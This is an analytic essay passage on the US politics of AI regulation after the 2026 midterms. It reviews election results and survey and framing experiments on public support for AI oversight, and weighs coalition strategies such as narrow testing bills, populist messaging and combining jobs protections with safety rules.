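Nine losses in twelve races is weaker evidence of a backlash than it looks. If every race had been a coin toss, a group would lose nine or more about 7% of the time (299 of the 4,096 possible outcomes). The races were also not independent, because Democrats won control of Congress that night and probably gained in most close contests at once. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but many Republicans without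 such backing would have lost too. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an incentive to impress its own donors.

Opposition to data centres is better evidence that AI mattered to voters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, judged that it helped to shape key races and fuel Democratic victories. That is encouraging for people who want rules, but it is a problem for a coalition that needs Republicans. Republican opposition to local data centres had risen sharply by the summer, but if Democrats come to treat the issue as their own, Republican politicians will have less reason to take it up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported Levendusky's point that either party could gain by convincing the public it has the right approach. That also gives each party a reason to avoid a joint success that would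 let the other share the credit.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

Campaigns will expose voters to arguments against AI rules, so majority support measured before they hear those arguments may not last. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey that tested this for one proposal with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The proposed rule would require tests of any AI program used for important decisions, such as those on loans, hiring and medical insurance claims. The government or an approved third party would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents read and rated five arguments for the rule and five against, in alternating order, before saying whether they favoured the rule.

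| Response | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the arguments for testing convincing (average of five) | 83% | 83% | 74% |
| Found the arguments against convincing (average of five) | 68% | 60% | 56% |
| Found convincing that federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 73% | 69% | 59% |
| Favoured the rule after all ten arguments | 84% | 81% | 63% |

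The survey asked for people's views only after presenting the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. The nearest comparison is the Massachusetts poll from that April, in which 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats favoured strict regulation. The later survey's figures are much higher, but testing software that decides loans is a more specific idea than "strict regulation", so the rise isn't good evidence that the arguments persuaded people.

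Large majorities of both parties in the survey favoured the rule just after reading the best case against it. Republicans found the opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did, but they supported the rule slightly more than Democrats. The claim that companies cut corners on safety convinced 84% of respondents and the claim about biased officials convinced 69%, so at least 53% found both convincing. These respondents could change sides if a campaign repeated only one of the two claims.

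The most convincing argument against oversight in every group was the fear that officials would be biased, and it did nearly as well among Democrats as among Republicans. The least convincing argument for oversight, again in every group, was that AI treats racial minorities, older people and women unfairly. These results suggest that leaving out the unfair treatment argument would help a campaigner with Democrats as well as Republicans.

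Support was lowest among independents, at 63%, and nearly half of them (46%) had heard little or nothing about AI. Support was also 11 points lower in the most Republican states than in the most Democratic ones, although Republicans as a group were more favourable than Democrats. The survey may have raised support by recruiting from online panels that people join voluntarily and by showing respondents, before any arguments, a list of ways AI had already caused harm.

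### How far framing moves support

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,142 Americans read either nothing or a short text about AI and the environment. Unlike the Maryland survey, it compared people who saw a message with a group that saw none. One text described how AI saves energy in buildings, and the other compared AI's electricity use with that of whole nations. The researchers attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist, and they had registered their predictions in advance.

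The texts strongly changed what people believed about AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher scores mean a better effect, people who read nothing averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. On a scale of the same length, it averaged 41.7 among people who read nothing. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points and the positive text lowered it by 4.2. Only the increase was statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.027), and that was in a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.054, just above the threshold.

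A 29-point change in belief came with a change of only about 5 points in support for regulation. Even people who had just read about AI's environmental benefits supported regulation by a clear margin, at around 37. Praising or attacking the technology would therefore do little to change support for AI rules. Attributing the text to a scientist or journalist hardly mattered.

The positive text was better at raising support for public spending on AI. It increased support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, though it had also praised AI's savings in buildings, which were the purpose of the subsidy.

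The main estimates pool Democrats and Republicans, who already disagree about AI's effect on the environment. A message that raises overall support by a few points could still be a poor choice for a coalition if most of the gain comes from Democrats.

### Staying narrow and technical

Supporters of oversight could ask for a few specific duties, such as testing and incident reports for the most capable models, and leave everything else alone. The best example is the FRONTIER Act, which has a sponsor from each party and does not address what chatbots say about politics. State legislators found early AI bills easier to pass when sponsors could present them as technical, and tests for weapons knowledge are hard for opponents to portray as censorship.

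The main risk is that few people will fight for a law requiring audits of AI labs. Parents worried about chatbots and workers worried about their jobs get nothing from an audit of Google DeepMind. Lawmakers can therefore drop the law in negotiations, or offer it in exchange for something its supporters dislike, as the June draft did when it paired audits with a freeze on state laws. A technical bill that the labs helped write is also the easiest to portray as the labs' own.

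### Joining the populist mood

Campaigners could instead attack the companies and their owners, which stirs more enthusiasm. A survey by Toscano and Stone found that 71% of voters saw AI as concerning or a big threat, and that Republican-aligned voters in Michigan and Louisiana were particularly willing to turn against candidates who backed preemption. Toscano and Stone warn that what people say about switching their vote deserves "a grain of salt". Still, a Republican senator from Louisiana has more reason to worry about those voters than about a safety researcher.

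Anti-elite anger may not lead to AI oversight. Navigator Research asked people to weigh an argument for building more data centres against one of two replies. The reply that companies should build responsibly and pay their share beat the argument by 44 points. The reply that called for slowing or stopping construction and complained that it made "tech billionaires even richer" won by only 4. The replies differed in what they demanded as well as whom they targeted, so the mention of billionaires may not explain the smaller lead. But a campaign that combines hostility to the rich with a ban on construction would lose many of the people it needs. Its supporters may also drop out once a company pays for its own power supply, even if no AI model has been tested.

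### Bargaining over jobs and safety together

A third possibility is to combine protection for workers and protection from dangerous AI in one bill. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow described, about 8 in 10 adults supported human control of AI and about 8 in 10 supported protection for workers, so at least about 6 in 10 must have supported both. Blue Rose Research found that 79% of voters were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses.

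Lawmakers can bargain to pass two measures that would each fail alone. Suppose one bloc values a safety rule at +3 and a jobs programme at −1, and another bloc values them the other way round. Each measure has one bloc for it and one against, but both blocs value the package at +2, so they vote for it. The bargain works only if each bloc wants its own measure more than it dislikes the other, and if neither measure can pass first. A bloc that already has its safety rule gains nothing by voting for the jobs programme.

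The parts also have different chances of surviving, because a later Congress can cut funding for a retraining programme while leaving the testing rule alone, and workers' representatives know this. Retraining is popular with voters, but Republican local officials were less keen on it than Democratic ones, and every added programme gives somebody another reason to vote no.

A cheaper jobs measure would reduce that risk. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 76% of voters wanted a federal law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Such a requirement needs little public money and resembles the FRONTIER Act's incident reporting for developers. Adding it to a narrow testing bill with a federal floor would give workers some stake in the law without creating a large new programme to oppose. It might still be too little to interest the unions that objected in June, and employers would have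 a new reason to lobby against the whole bill.
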